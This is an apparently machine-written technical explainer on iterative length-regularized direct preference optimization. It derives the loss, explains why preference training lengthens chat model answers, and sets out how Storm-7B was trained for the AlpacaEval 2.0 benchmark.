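# Iterative length-regularized DPO and the Storm-7B result on AlpacaEval 2.0

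## Preference training and the problem of long answers

Storm-7B is a chat model with 7 billion parameters that seven researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Shanghai AI Laboratory released openly in June 2024. They further trained an existing open model, openchat-3.5-0106, in several rounds on ranked pairs of answers, and penalized long answers in the later rounds. They call the method iterative length-regularized direct preference optimization, or iLR-DPO.

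Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) claim in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* that Storm-7B matches GPT-4 Preview, an OpenAI model from November 2023, on AlpacaEval 2.0, and that its performance improved "without increasing verbosity". The benchmark has 805 prompts, and GPT-4 Preview both writes the baseline answers and judges which answer is better. Storm-7B reached a length-controlled win rate of 50.5%, which estimates how often the judge would prefer its answers if both models' answers were equally long. Liu, Zhou and colleagues repeat both claims in the *Storm-7B* model card on the hosting site Hugging Face, and call Storm-7B the first open model "comparable to the GPT-4 series" on the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard.

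The two claims are connected because preference training, the usual way to raise a chat model's score, also makes its answers longer.

### Preference pairs and reward models

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of good example answers. Preference training instead uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person or another model has ranked one answer (the chosen one) above the other (the rejected one). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that such judgements are often easier to collect than expert-written answers.

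A reward model turns comparisons into scores. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, meant to predict how much people, or a stronger model, would like the answer. The link between scores and comparisons is usually the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

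The left side is the probability that a rater prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ for prompt $x$; $r$ is the reward, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so a reward of −5 can't be interpreted without knowing the other answer's reward. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 for $y_1$ gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%.

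Developers train a reward model to give high probability to the rankings in the data by minimizing the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. The rankings don't record why raters preferred an answer, so if chosen answers tend to be longer, the model can lower its loss by giving longer answers higher scores, even if the raters chose them for other reasons.

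In the older pipeline, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers then train the chat model, commonly with an algorithm called PPO, to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. They subtract a penalty from the score for diverging from the starting model, because the reward model is reliable only for text similar to its training data.

### Direct preference optimization

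Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the reinforcement learning. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), rests on the fact that the RLHF objective has an exact solution on paper. For a given reward $r$, the best model is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on drift. The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute it in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But one can solve the equation for the reward:

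$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The troublesome last term is the same for both answers to a prompt, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between their rewards, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that involves nothing except the probabilities of the language model itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sigma(\beta\, m_i)$$

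Here $N$ is the number of preference pairs in the dataset, and $m_i$ is the value that pair number $i$ gives to

$$m = \big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)\big] - \big[\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to answer $y$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability assigned by the reference model, a frozen copy against which DPO measures change. The preference margin $m$ is how much training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer relative to that of the rejected one.

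Suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −120 and the rejected one −110. At the start of training, the model is identical to the reference, so the margin is 0, $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Some steps later, the model gives the chosen answer −112 and the rejected one −114. The chosen answer has gained 8 and the rejected one has lost 4, so the margin is 12. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss is $-\log\sigma(1.2)$, or 0.26. The pair's weight in the gradient also falls from 0.5 to 0.23, because DPO weights each pair by how wrongly the model still orders it.

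The DPO loss has no explicit term for length. iLR-DPO adds the difference in token count between the two answers inside the same logistic function.

### From a fixed dataset to rounds

Standard DPO is offline, so developers collect the preference pairs once, often from a public dataset of other models' answers, and train on them. As training proceeds, the model's own answers move away from those in the pairs, and the data become less relevant to what it writes. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) argues that a fixed dataset would have to cover the whole space of prompts and answers evenly to guarantee the best model, and that the number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length.

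Iterative DPO replaces the fixed dataset with a new one in each round. Liu and colleagues describe the general form of a round as follows.

1. Draw prompts from a prompt set.
2. Let the latest version of the model write two answers to each prompt, sampled independently.
3. Score both answers with the reward model. The higher score marks the chosen answer, the lower the rejected one.
4. Freeze a copy of the latest model as the reference, and train the model on the new pairs.
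5. Start the next round with the result.

Iterative DPO uses a reward model, which standard DPO does not, but only to label the training data. The training still uses the simple DPO loss or a variant of it.

Iterative DPO was about half a year old when Storm-7B appeared. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023) had introduced it under that name in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*. Xiong and colleagues and a team at Snorkel AI had developed versions that used an external reward signal, while Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had let the model grade its own answers.

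These versions differ in how they choose answer pairs and which reference model they use. Xu and colleagues sampled four answers per prompt and kept the best and the worst, which gives a clearer contrast than two random samples. Xiong and colleagues measured drift from the original model in every round. The Snorkel team reset the reference to the previous round's model, and Liu and colleagues do the same. With a reset reference, $\beta$ restrains the change within each round but does not limit the total change across rounds. Xiong and colleagues observe that this design resembles maximizing reward without a penalty on drift. Any bias in the reward model can therefore shift the trained model further than it would with a fixed reference.

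Training a model on its own answers seems to help. In *AIPO*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 60,000 pairs, keeping the prompts and ranking model the same and changing only the source of the answers. The model won 16.4% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0 when trained on answers from an existing dataset and 25.2% when trained on its own. Its replies were also longer in the second case, averaging 2,198 characters instead of 1,623. Correcting for length reduces the gain from 8.8 points to 2.9.

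### Why the answers grow

The bias toward long answers begins in the preference data. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied three preference datasets in *A Long Way to Go*: WebGPT (questions answered from the web, with human labels), Stack (technical questions, ranked by upvotes) and RLCD (dialogues with machine-made preferences). They trained a reward model on each dataset and used it in RLHF with PPO.

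| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer is the chosen one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of reward with length, same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average answer before training, tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average answer after training, tokens | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain left at equal length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |

How strongly a dataset favors longer answers does not predict the size of the effect. WebGPT's data favors them the least, but its reward model tracks length most closely and its answers more than double in length. Singhal and colleagues trace this to what is easy for a reward model to learn. On most pairs, the model scored the two answers almost equally. The pairs on which it was confident were largely those where the longer answer had won, and its confident mistakes were mostly on pairs where the shorter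 one had. Removing the imbalance from the data did not reliably fix the problem. On WebGPT, it brought the correlation with length to about zero, but the reward model then picked the right answer only 52.6% of the time. On RLCD, the correlation stayed at 0.62.

Singhal and colleagues then dropped the reward model and rewarded the chat model only for reaching a target length. An automatic judge preferred the result to the starting model in 56% of cases on WebGPT, compared with 58% for training with the real reward model. On RLCD the figures were 64% and 63%. The judge does not seem to have simply favored length, because the longest of eight answers from the starting WebGPT model were longer than those from length-only training but won only 48% of cases. The researchers suspect that the penalty for drifting from the starting model kept the length-trained model from padding its answers with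 repetition and led it to give fuller descriptions.

Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) showed in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that DPO also produces overlong answers, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In the dialogue data from the AI company Anthropic, chosen answers average 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, a gap of 5% that is small compared with the standard deviation of about 74 tokens. In a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts, the averages are 37.9 and 35.2. The DPO models trained on these data wrote answers about twice as long on average, well outside the range of lengths in either set.

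Imitating the training data cannot explain a doubling in length. Park and colleagues examined the implicit reward of DPO models, which is $\beta$ times the increase in an answer's log-probability over the reference model. On the training pairs, this reward had little or no correlation with length. On answers that the trained models wrote themselves, where the dataset had no examples to correct a length bias, length explained 30 to 46% of the variation in reward.

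Fresh pairs in every round should help with this because they cover the region that a fixed dataset misses. But a reward model labels those pairs, and if it favours long answers, each round starts from the longer answers of the last and the reward model again selects the longer ones. Growth of 40% a round would nearly triple the length in three rounds. Shen and colleagues observed that iterative training amplified the problem, as did Liu and colleagues. Shen and colleagues hypothesize that the similarity between two answers from the same model also contributes, because forcing their probabilities apart produces oversized updates.

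Judge models also tend to prefer longer answers, so a benchmark may reward growth in length instead of exposing it. Park and colleagues cite earlier work in which the win rates of 13-billion-parameter models correlated at 0.96 with the number of distinct tokens in their answers. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) still give length as their example of a recurring bias in both RLHF and DPO.

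### Length and verbosity

Length is a count of tokens or characters, while verbosity is the use of words that add no substance, so the count alone doesn't show whether an answer is verbose. An explanation of how to replace a car's brake pads may need 800 words, and it isn't verbose if every step is necessary. Naming the largest planet in the solar system takes one word. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, asked several chat models to name that planet. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a short reply, but most of it was unnecessary because it added Jupiter's diameter in two units and a comparison with Earth, all of it correct.

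Borisov and colleagues measure verbosity as the number of characters beyond a minimal sufficient answer. This works because they picked 304 prompts for which such an answer exists. Nobody has written one for most of what people ask a chat model, and the training loss requires a number for every pair, so developers count tokens instead.

Token count has some merit as a stand-in for verbosity. Liu and colleagues print an answer about why the moon is visible by day, from a version of their model trained without the penalty. It goes through the same few causes in two numbered lists and sums them up four times. A penalty on tokens encourages a model to drop the repetitions, but it also encourages the model to drop a needed step from the brake instructions. Liu and colleagues acknowledge among their limitations that length and verbosity "are not necessarily correlated", and they suggest that future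 work train a reward model for verbosity itself. They also shift between the two terms, claiming no increase in verbosity in the abstract and no substantial increase in response length in the conclusion, though a token count can check only the second claim.

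## What the length penalty does to the training loss

Length-regularized DPO (LR-DPO) adds one term to the DPO loss, a small constant times the difference in length between the two answers in each pair. The term shortens answers by changing how much the model learns from each pair, even though training can't change the term's value and its plus sign looks wrong for a penalty.

### Deriving the loss

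Park and colleagues, who call the method R-DPO, start from the RLHF objective, in which a model earns reward and pays for drifting from the reference model. They add a charge for every token:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - \alpha|y|\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in answer $y$, $\alpha$ is the price of a token, and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures the drift. The DPO derivation works for any reward, so it also works for the reward minus the charge. The best model is

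$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{(r(x,y)-\alpha|y|)/\beta}$$

Solving for the reward moves the charge to the other side of the equation, where it becomes positive:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x) + \alpha|y|$$

In the difference between the two answers' rewards, the $Z(x)$ term cancels, as it does in DPO, but the length term doesn't unless the answers are equally long. It leaves $\alpha$ times the length margin $\ell = |y_w| - |y_l|$, the number of tokens in the chosen answer minus the number in the rejected one. With $m$ again standing for the preference margin, the loss is

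$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LR\text{-}DPO}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sigma(\beta\,m_i + \alpha\,\ell_i)$$

If $\alpha$ is zero, this is the DPO loss. Liu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.02 for Storm-7B.

A more general loss already existed. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, introduced multi-objective direct preference optimization (MODPO), which trains a model for several goals at once. Jie Liu and Zhanhui Zhou are the lead authors of both that paper and the one on Storm-7B. In MODPO, preference pairs represent one goal, such as helpfulness, and a separate reward function represents each of the others, such as harmlessness or factual accuracy. With one extra reward $r_2$, and weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ on the two goals, the loss for a pair is

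$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{w_1}\Big[\beta\,m - w_2\big(r_2(x,y_w) - r_2(x,y_l)\big)\Big]\right)$$

MODPO becomes LR-DPO when $w_1$ is 1, $w_2$ is $\alpha$ and the extra reward is $-|y|$. The loss subtracts this negative reward, so the length term again has a plus sign. Implementing MODPO takes two more lines of code than DPO.

Zhou and colleagues also prove that the extra term does not limit which preferences the model can learn. Any reward function is equivalent to one of the form $\beta$ times a log-probability ratio minus an arbitrary function of prompt and answer, and length is one such function. They also describe a limiting case in which a coin flip decides which answer in each pair counts as chosen, so only the extra reward steers the model. If that reward is $-|y|$, the best model is the reference model with every answer's probability multiplied by $e^{-\alpha|y|/\beta}$ and then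 rescaled. With $\alpha = 0.02$ and $\beta = 0.1$, each extra token cuts an answer's relative probability by 18%.

### Why a plus sign penalizes length

The loss applies the logistic function to a number called the logit to get the probability that the chosen answer wins. In DPO, the model can raise the logit only by raising the preference margin. LR-DPO also includes the length margin in the logit, which contributes to it even before training starts.

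Suppose the chosen answer is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one. With $\alpha = 0.02$, the logit starts at 2, which corresponds to an 88% chance that the chosen answer wins. The loss is already low, so the model learns little from this pair. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter, the logit starts at −2 and the predicted chance is only 12%. Reducing the loss then requires a large increase in the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one.

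One can also read the term as a correction for bias. The equation for $r$ above splits the raters' reward into a part that the model should learn and a bonus of $\alpha$ per token for length. If the raters, or the reward model in their place, overvalue each token by $\alpha$, the term removes that bias and the model learns the rest of the reward. If they overvalue it by less, the model learns to write shorter responses than the preferences justify.

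The sign of the length margin is easy to get wrong. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, gives the penalized objective correctly but puts a minus in front of the length margin in the loss, where there should be a plus. With a minus, the loss is higher, other things equal, when the preferred answer is the longer one, so the model learns most from those pairs. A developer who copied that formula would give the model a bonus of $\alpha$ for every extra token instead of a penalty.

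The length term also has to be inside the logistic function to affect training. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) prints the R-DPO formula with the term outside it. The answers in a pair are already written, so their token counts don't depend on the model's parameters, and a length term added outside the function has a gradient of zero. But the paper reports somewhat shorter answers with R-DPO (1,613 on average, down from 1,709), so the code may well have had the term in the right place.

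### How the loss reweights pairs

The gradient, which gives the direction and size of each training step, shows what the length term does. For one pair it is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m - \alpha\ell)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

The bracketed term is the same as in DPO, so a training step raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Length appears only in the factor $\sigma(-\beta m - \alpha\ell)$, which weights the pair. At the start of a round, the model is identical to its reference, so $m$ is zero and length alone determines the weight. With $\alpha = 0.02$, the weights are as follows.

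| Length margin, tokens | −200 | −100 | −50 | 0 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight at the start of a round | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

A negative length margin means the shorter answer won. A win by the shorter answer counts about seven times as much as a win by the longer one when they differ by 100 tokens, and 55 times as much when they differ by 200. Park and colleagues describe the term as a per-example learning rate that changes in proportion to the difference in length. This is accurate for small differences, but the logistic curve flattens for large ones. The weight on a win by the longer answer falls by 0.38 over the first 100 tokens and by only 0.10 over the next 100.

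These weights can reverse the overall push on length. For example, a dataset might contain pairs whose answers always differ by 100 tokens, with the longer one winning 60% of the time. Under DPO, every pair starts with a weight of 0.5. Multiplied by their share of the dataset, the pairs won by the longer answer contribute 0.30 and the rest contribute 0.20, so the model learns to write longer answers. Under LR-DPO, the contributions are 0.07 and 0.35, so the model learns to write shorter ones.

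The two sides balance only if the longer answer wins 88% of the time. In the datasets that Singhal and colleagues studied, it won far less often. A reward model may favor length more than human raters do, but a penalty of 0.02 is large enough to outweigh a considerable bias.

As training proceeds, the preference margin grows and begins to affect the weights as well. How soon this happens depends on $\beta$. Liu and colleagues tried values of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter than the rejected one, the pair's weight falls to 0.5 when the preference margin reaches 20 with $\beta = 0.1$, or 200 with $\beta = 0.01$. Length therefore dominates the weights for more of the round when $\beta$ is smaller.

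The weight can get very close to zero but never becomes negative, so the penalty can nearly remove a pair's effect on training but can't push the model toward the rejected answer, even when that answer is shorter. For example, if the chosen answer is 500 tokens longer and only slightly better, LR-DPO still pushes the model toward it, with a weight of 0.00005.

### What a token costs at the optimum

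The derivation implies a different result from this. It assumes that the labels are random in the way the Bradley-Terry model describes, so that an answer with a small lead in reward wins only slightly more often than it loses. Under that assumption, the loss is lowest when the logit of every pair equals the true difference in reward between the chosen and the rejected answer, $\Delta r$:

$$\beta m + \alpha\ell = \Delta r \qquad\text{so}\qquad m = \frac{\Delta r - \alpha\ell}{\beta}$$

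With $\alpha = 0.02$, the formula subtracts one unit of reward for every 50 extra tokens. If an answer's reward is one unit higher than the other's and it is 50 tokens longer, $m$ is zero and the model should keep the two answers' relative probabilities unchanged. If it is 100 tokens longer with the same reward gap, $m$ is negative and the model should shift toward the lower-reward answer.

A lead of one unit of reward is fairly large, since it means raters prefer the answer 73% of the time. Even so, the ideal model shifts away from that answer if it is more than 50 tokens longer than the alternative. The penalty per token is the same for every prompt, and it applies equally to padding and necessary steps.

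$\beta$ determines how far the model moves for a given net reward, but it does not affect the exchange rate. With $\beta = 0.1$, a net reward of 1 gives a preference margin of 10, and with $\beta = 0.01$ it gives 100.

### Labels without uncertainty

Liu and colleagues use this optimum to explain the penalty. They write that $\beta m + \alpha\ell$ represents the same underlying reward "after convergence" whatever the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The preference margin must therefore be smaller when the length margin is positive and larger when it is negative.

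The argument would hold if the labels were drawn at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities. But in Storm-7B's later rounds, the answer with the higher score is always the chosen one, so the labels reflect the order of the scores but not the size of the gap. Scores of −5.0 and −5.1 give the same label as scores of −5.0 and −9.0, even though under Bradley-Terry the higher-scoring answer would win 52% of the time in the first case and 98% in the second.

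With such hard labels, the loss has no finite optimum. $-\log\sigma(z)$ keeps falling toward zero as $z$ grows, so a larger preference margin always lowers the loss for every pair. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) analyze the same problem for DPO in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. If raters always prefer one answer to another, the Bradley-Terry model can represent this only as an infinite difference in reward. The optimal model then gives the losing answer a probability of zero, however strong the penalty for drifting from the reference model. This can also happen in a small dataset, where an answer that would win 80% of the time may by chance win every recorded comparison.

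Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that ordinary RLHF suffers less from this because its reward model never fits the data perfectly and so gives finite scores. DPO lacks that protection because it skips the reward model. Iterative DPO has a reward model with finite scores, but it also loses the protection because it reduces those scores to labels.

If the optimal margin is infinite, adding a finite length term leaves it infinite. To see what happens during training, suppose the model could adjust each pair's preference margin independently, by small gradient steps. The table shows three pairs with $\alpha = 0.02$ and $\beta = 0.1$. The early column is taken when the pair with equally long responses reaches a margin of 10, and the late column after 56 times as much training. The last column gives the ideal optimum for random labels and a reward lead of 1.

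| Length margin, tokens | Preference margin, early | Preference margin, late | Ideal optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 31 | −10 |
| 0 | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| −100 | 19 | 70 | 30 |

Liu and colleagues are right about the direction of the effect. At every stage, the pair with the longer chosen answer has the smallest preference margin. The gaps between the rows approach 20, the value the ideal formula gives. But all three margins keep growing, whereas the ideal margin for the first pair is negative. With hard labels and enough training, the model would come to overwhelmingly prefer the longer answer in that pair, with or without the penalty.

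So the penalty depends on stopping training early. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues name early stopping as a practical guard against this kind of overfitting, and Liu and colleagues train for one epoch per round, so the model sees each pair once. The weights on the pairs at the start of the round then matter most, and they differ sharply between pairs with long winners and pairs with short ones.

Treating the pairs as independent is a simplification, and part of Liu and colleagues' argument holds without it. A real model uses the same parameters for every pair and can't memorize thousands of them in one pass. It learns general tendencies first, and length is one of the easiest to learn. To a model that could react only to length, the labels would look random, because the longer answer sometimes wins and sometimes loses. If answers 100 tokens longer win 70% of the time, DPO with $\beta = 0.1$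 has a finite optimum for such a model, at a margin of 8.5 in favor of the longer answer. The LR-DPO optimum is a margin of 11.5 in favor of the shorter answer. The convergence argument therefore works for broad tendencies across the dataset but fails for individual pairs.

### Penalizing the labels instead

A penalty could also act earlier, when the reward model picks the chosen answer. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) describes a form of iterative DPO that ranks answers by the model's own implicit reward minus $\alpha$ times each answer's length, then applies ordinary DPO. The researchers choose $\alpha$ before training by searching for the value that makes chosen and rejected answers equally long on average. They note that this avoids computationally intensive tuning, since testing a value of $\alpha$ requires only relabeling the data.

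Subtracting a length penalty from the rewards before labeling can reverse a preference, which LR-DPO cannot do with hard labels. Suppose one answer has 500 tokens and a reward of −5.0, and another has 400 tokens and a reward of −5.5. With a penalty of 0.02 per token, LR-DPO marks the longer answer as chosen and trains on the pair with a weight of 0.12. Subtracting the same penalty before labeling changes the scores to −15.0 and −13.5, so the shorter answer becomes the chosen one, and DPO trains on the pair with a weight of 0.5.

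A weakness of the deduction is that it affects a pair only if it is large enough to change the order of the two scores. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, the researchers deducted 0.001 per unit of length before labeling, the value they had found most effective in the first round. Over four rounds, answers became only slightly shorter and performance fell.

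### Why rounds compound

Each round of Storm-7B's training takes the latest model as the new reference. In the ideal case, a round multiplies the probabilities of its reference by $e^{(r-\alpha|y|)/\beta}$ and rescales them. The next round starts from the result and multiplies again. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same, the model after $K$ rounds is

$$\pi_{K+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_1(y \mid x)\, e^{K(r(x,y)-\alpha|y|)/\beta}$$

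where $\pi_1$ is the original model. This is the same model that one round would produce with $\beta$ divided by $K$. Three rounds at 0.1 amount to one round at 0.033, so the tie to the original model is a third as strong. With a fixed reference, the target would be the same in every round, and fresh data would only help the model get closer to it.

If every round includes the length penalty, the reward and the penalty accumulate at the same rate, so 50 extra tokens still offset one unit of reward. Liu and colleagues left the penalty out of the first round. If the reward and $\beta$ had been the same in all three rounds, the reward would have counted three times and the penalty twice, so it would take 75 extra tokens to offset one unit of reward overall.

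Errors also accumulate across rounds. Suppose the reward model overvalues each token by a small amount $b$. After $K$ rounds, the exponent contains $K(b-\alpha)|y|/\beta$, so answers get longer with every round if $b$ is larger than $\alpha$ and shorter if it is smaller. If $b$ exceeds $\alpha$ by 0.001 and $\beta = 0.1$, then among equally good answers, one with 100 extra tokens gains a factor of 2.7 in relative probability after one round and a factor of 20 after three. The loss contains no target length, and any mismatch between $\alpha$ and $b$ has a larger effect with more rounds.

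Resetting the reference model returns the preference margin to zero for every new pair. A pair whose chosen answer is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one therefore starts each penalized round with a weight of 0.12, regardless of what the model learned before.

Real training stops short of the ideal optimum, but there is evidence that the effects of successive references accumulate. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), another survey, covers stepwise DPO, which splits a fixed preference dataset into stages and uses the model from each stage as the reference for the next. The reference model's log-probability gap between chosen and rejected answers widened steadily from stage to stage.

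Chen, He and colleagues (2026) study the long-run behavior of such loops in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*. They analyze a relative of DPO called identity preference optimization, which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues designed to keep the penalty on drift effective even with hard labels. There too, each round multiplies the reference by a factor that depends on the preferences. Chen and colleagues vary how many of the answers come from the latest model and how far each round updates the reference. When both are high and the updates are aggressive, the model can oscillate indefinitely if the preferences form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, or collapse onto a few answers if the preferences form a consistent order. They find similar behavior in DPO.

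A reward model scores every answer with a number, and rankings based on those scores can't form a cycle, so the relevant risk for Storm-7B is collapse. Its later rounds sample all their answers from the latest model and completely replace the reference model, which are the most self-reinforcing choices for both settings. However, Storm-7B trains for only three rounds of one epoch each, so a result about long-run behavior may not apply, and Chen and colleagues also identify settings under which the loop is stable.

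## How Storm-7B was trained

Liu and colleagues built Storm-7B from three components already released by other groups: a chat model to start from (openchat-3.5-0106), a dataset of prompts with ranked answers (Nectar) and a reward model (Starling-RM-34B). GPT-4 ranked the answers in Nectar, and the reward model was trained on those rankings. All three rounds therefore trained Storm-7B toward answers that GPT-4 would probably rank highly.

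### The starting model

openchat-3.5-0106 is a version of Mistral-7B-v0.1, an open model from the French company Mistral AI, fine-tuned for conversation. OpenChat, the project behind it, released it on January 6, 2024, and trains its models with a method called conditioned reinforcement learning fine-tuning (C-RLFT).

*OpenChat* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) introduced C-RLFT, a method for fine-tuning on chat data of uneven quality. The data came from about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. GPT-4 wrote the answers in about 6,000 of them, and the weaker GPT-3.5 wrote the rest. Every GPT-4 conversation got a reward of 1, and every GPT-3.5 conversation got a smaller one. Despite the method's name, ordinary fine-tuning can produce the best model under these rewards without reinforcement learning. Each conversation is weighted by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its reward,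 so the model learns more from a GPT-4 conversation than from a GPT-3.5 one. Each conversation also has a label for the model that wrote its answers, and users put the GPT-4 label in their prompts to get answers of that kind.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The developers' card for openchat-3.5-0106, reproduced on Hugging Face's *openchat-3.5-0106-GGUF* page, gives benchmark scores but doesn't list the training data, so it is unclear how much GPT-4 text this version was trained on. Storm-7B uses the same prompt format, and its prompts still include a GPT-4 label.

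### The prompts and rankings

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, created Nectar in 2023 to train an earlier chat model, Starling-7B. It contains 183,000 prompts with seven answers each, according to The Decoder's *Starling-7B is a compact but capable LLM trained with AI feedback*. The seven answers to each prompt form 21 pairs, for a total of 3.8 million comparisons. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) traces the prompts to six public collections, including Anthropic's dialogue data and logs of real conversations with chat models. The answers come from models ranging from GPT-4 to the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral.

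GPT-4 ranked the seven answers to each prompt. It tends to favor the answers it reads first, so the Berkeley team devised a procedure to counter this. In *Are You Sure?*, Devine (2024) adapted the procedure for a similar dataset by shuffling the answers and having GPT-4 comment on them in a random order before ranking them.

GPT-4 ranked each set of answers in Nectar only once, and its rankings can change when it ranks the same answers again. Devine had it rank 2,714 sets of seven answers five times each, changing only the order in which the answers were presented and commented on. Only 8.4% of top answers came first all five times, and 20.2% of bottom answers came last all five times. The inconsistency also affected training. A model trained on the more consistently ranked half of the prompts beat one trained on all of them in five of six languages. Devine's prompts covered 62 languages,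 so GPT-4 may be more consistent on Nectar, which is all in English.

### The reward model

Zhu, Frick and colleagues, in *Starling-RM-34B*, describe how they turned Yi-34B-Chat, a 34-billion-parameter chat model, into a reward model. They removed its last layer, which predicts the next token, and added one that outputs a single number. They then trained it on Nectar with a loss that extends the Bradley-Terry model from pairs to whole rankings. If $y_1$ to $y_7$ are the answers in GPT-4's order, the probability of that order is

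$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_7 \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{6} \frac{e^{r(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{7} e^{r(x,y_j)}}$$

The first factor is the probability that $y_1$ wins among all seven answers, the second is the probability that $y_2$ wins among the remaining six, and so on. With only two answers, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

Zhu and colleagues tested how often the reward model gives the better answer the higher score. It did so in 80.7% of comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between the answers of two anonymous models. The figure was 78.2% for comparisons of safe and unsafe answers and 71.2% for a test of truthfulness. The reward model ranked first at the launch of *RewardBench*, a benchmark for reward models from the Allen Institute for AI. But Zhu and colleagues warn that it probably shares GPT-4's preferences, including those for longer answers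 and certain formats.

The same group had already combined these three components in the chat model *Starling-LM-7B-beta*. According to its model card, they trained it from openchat-3.5-0106 with Nectar and Starling-RM-34B, using PPO, and its output "can be verbose in rare cases". It is the model most similar to Storm-7B, which differs mainly in the training method.

### The three rounds

Liu and colleagues trained the model three times, with a different set of preference pairs each time.

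| Round | Source of the two answers | Source of the ranking | Length penalty ($\alpha$) | Mean reward of the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nectar's two top-ranked answers | GPT-4 | none | −6.57 |
| 2 | The model after round 1 | Starling-RM-34B | 0.02 | −5.28 |
| 3 | The model after round 2 | Starling-RM-34B | 0.02 | −4.31 |

Round 1 is standard offline DPO on Nectar, a public dataset. GPT-4's first-ranked answer is the chosen one, its second-ranked answer is the rejected one, and the other five go unused. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that Nectar's ranked lists carry a richer training signal than simple pairs. Storm-7B gets that extra information only through the reward model. The top two answers are also close together, and Devine's results suggest that GPT-4 would reverse many of these choices if it ranked the answers again.

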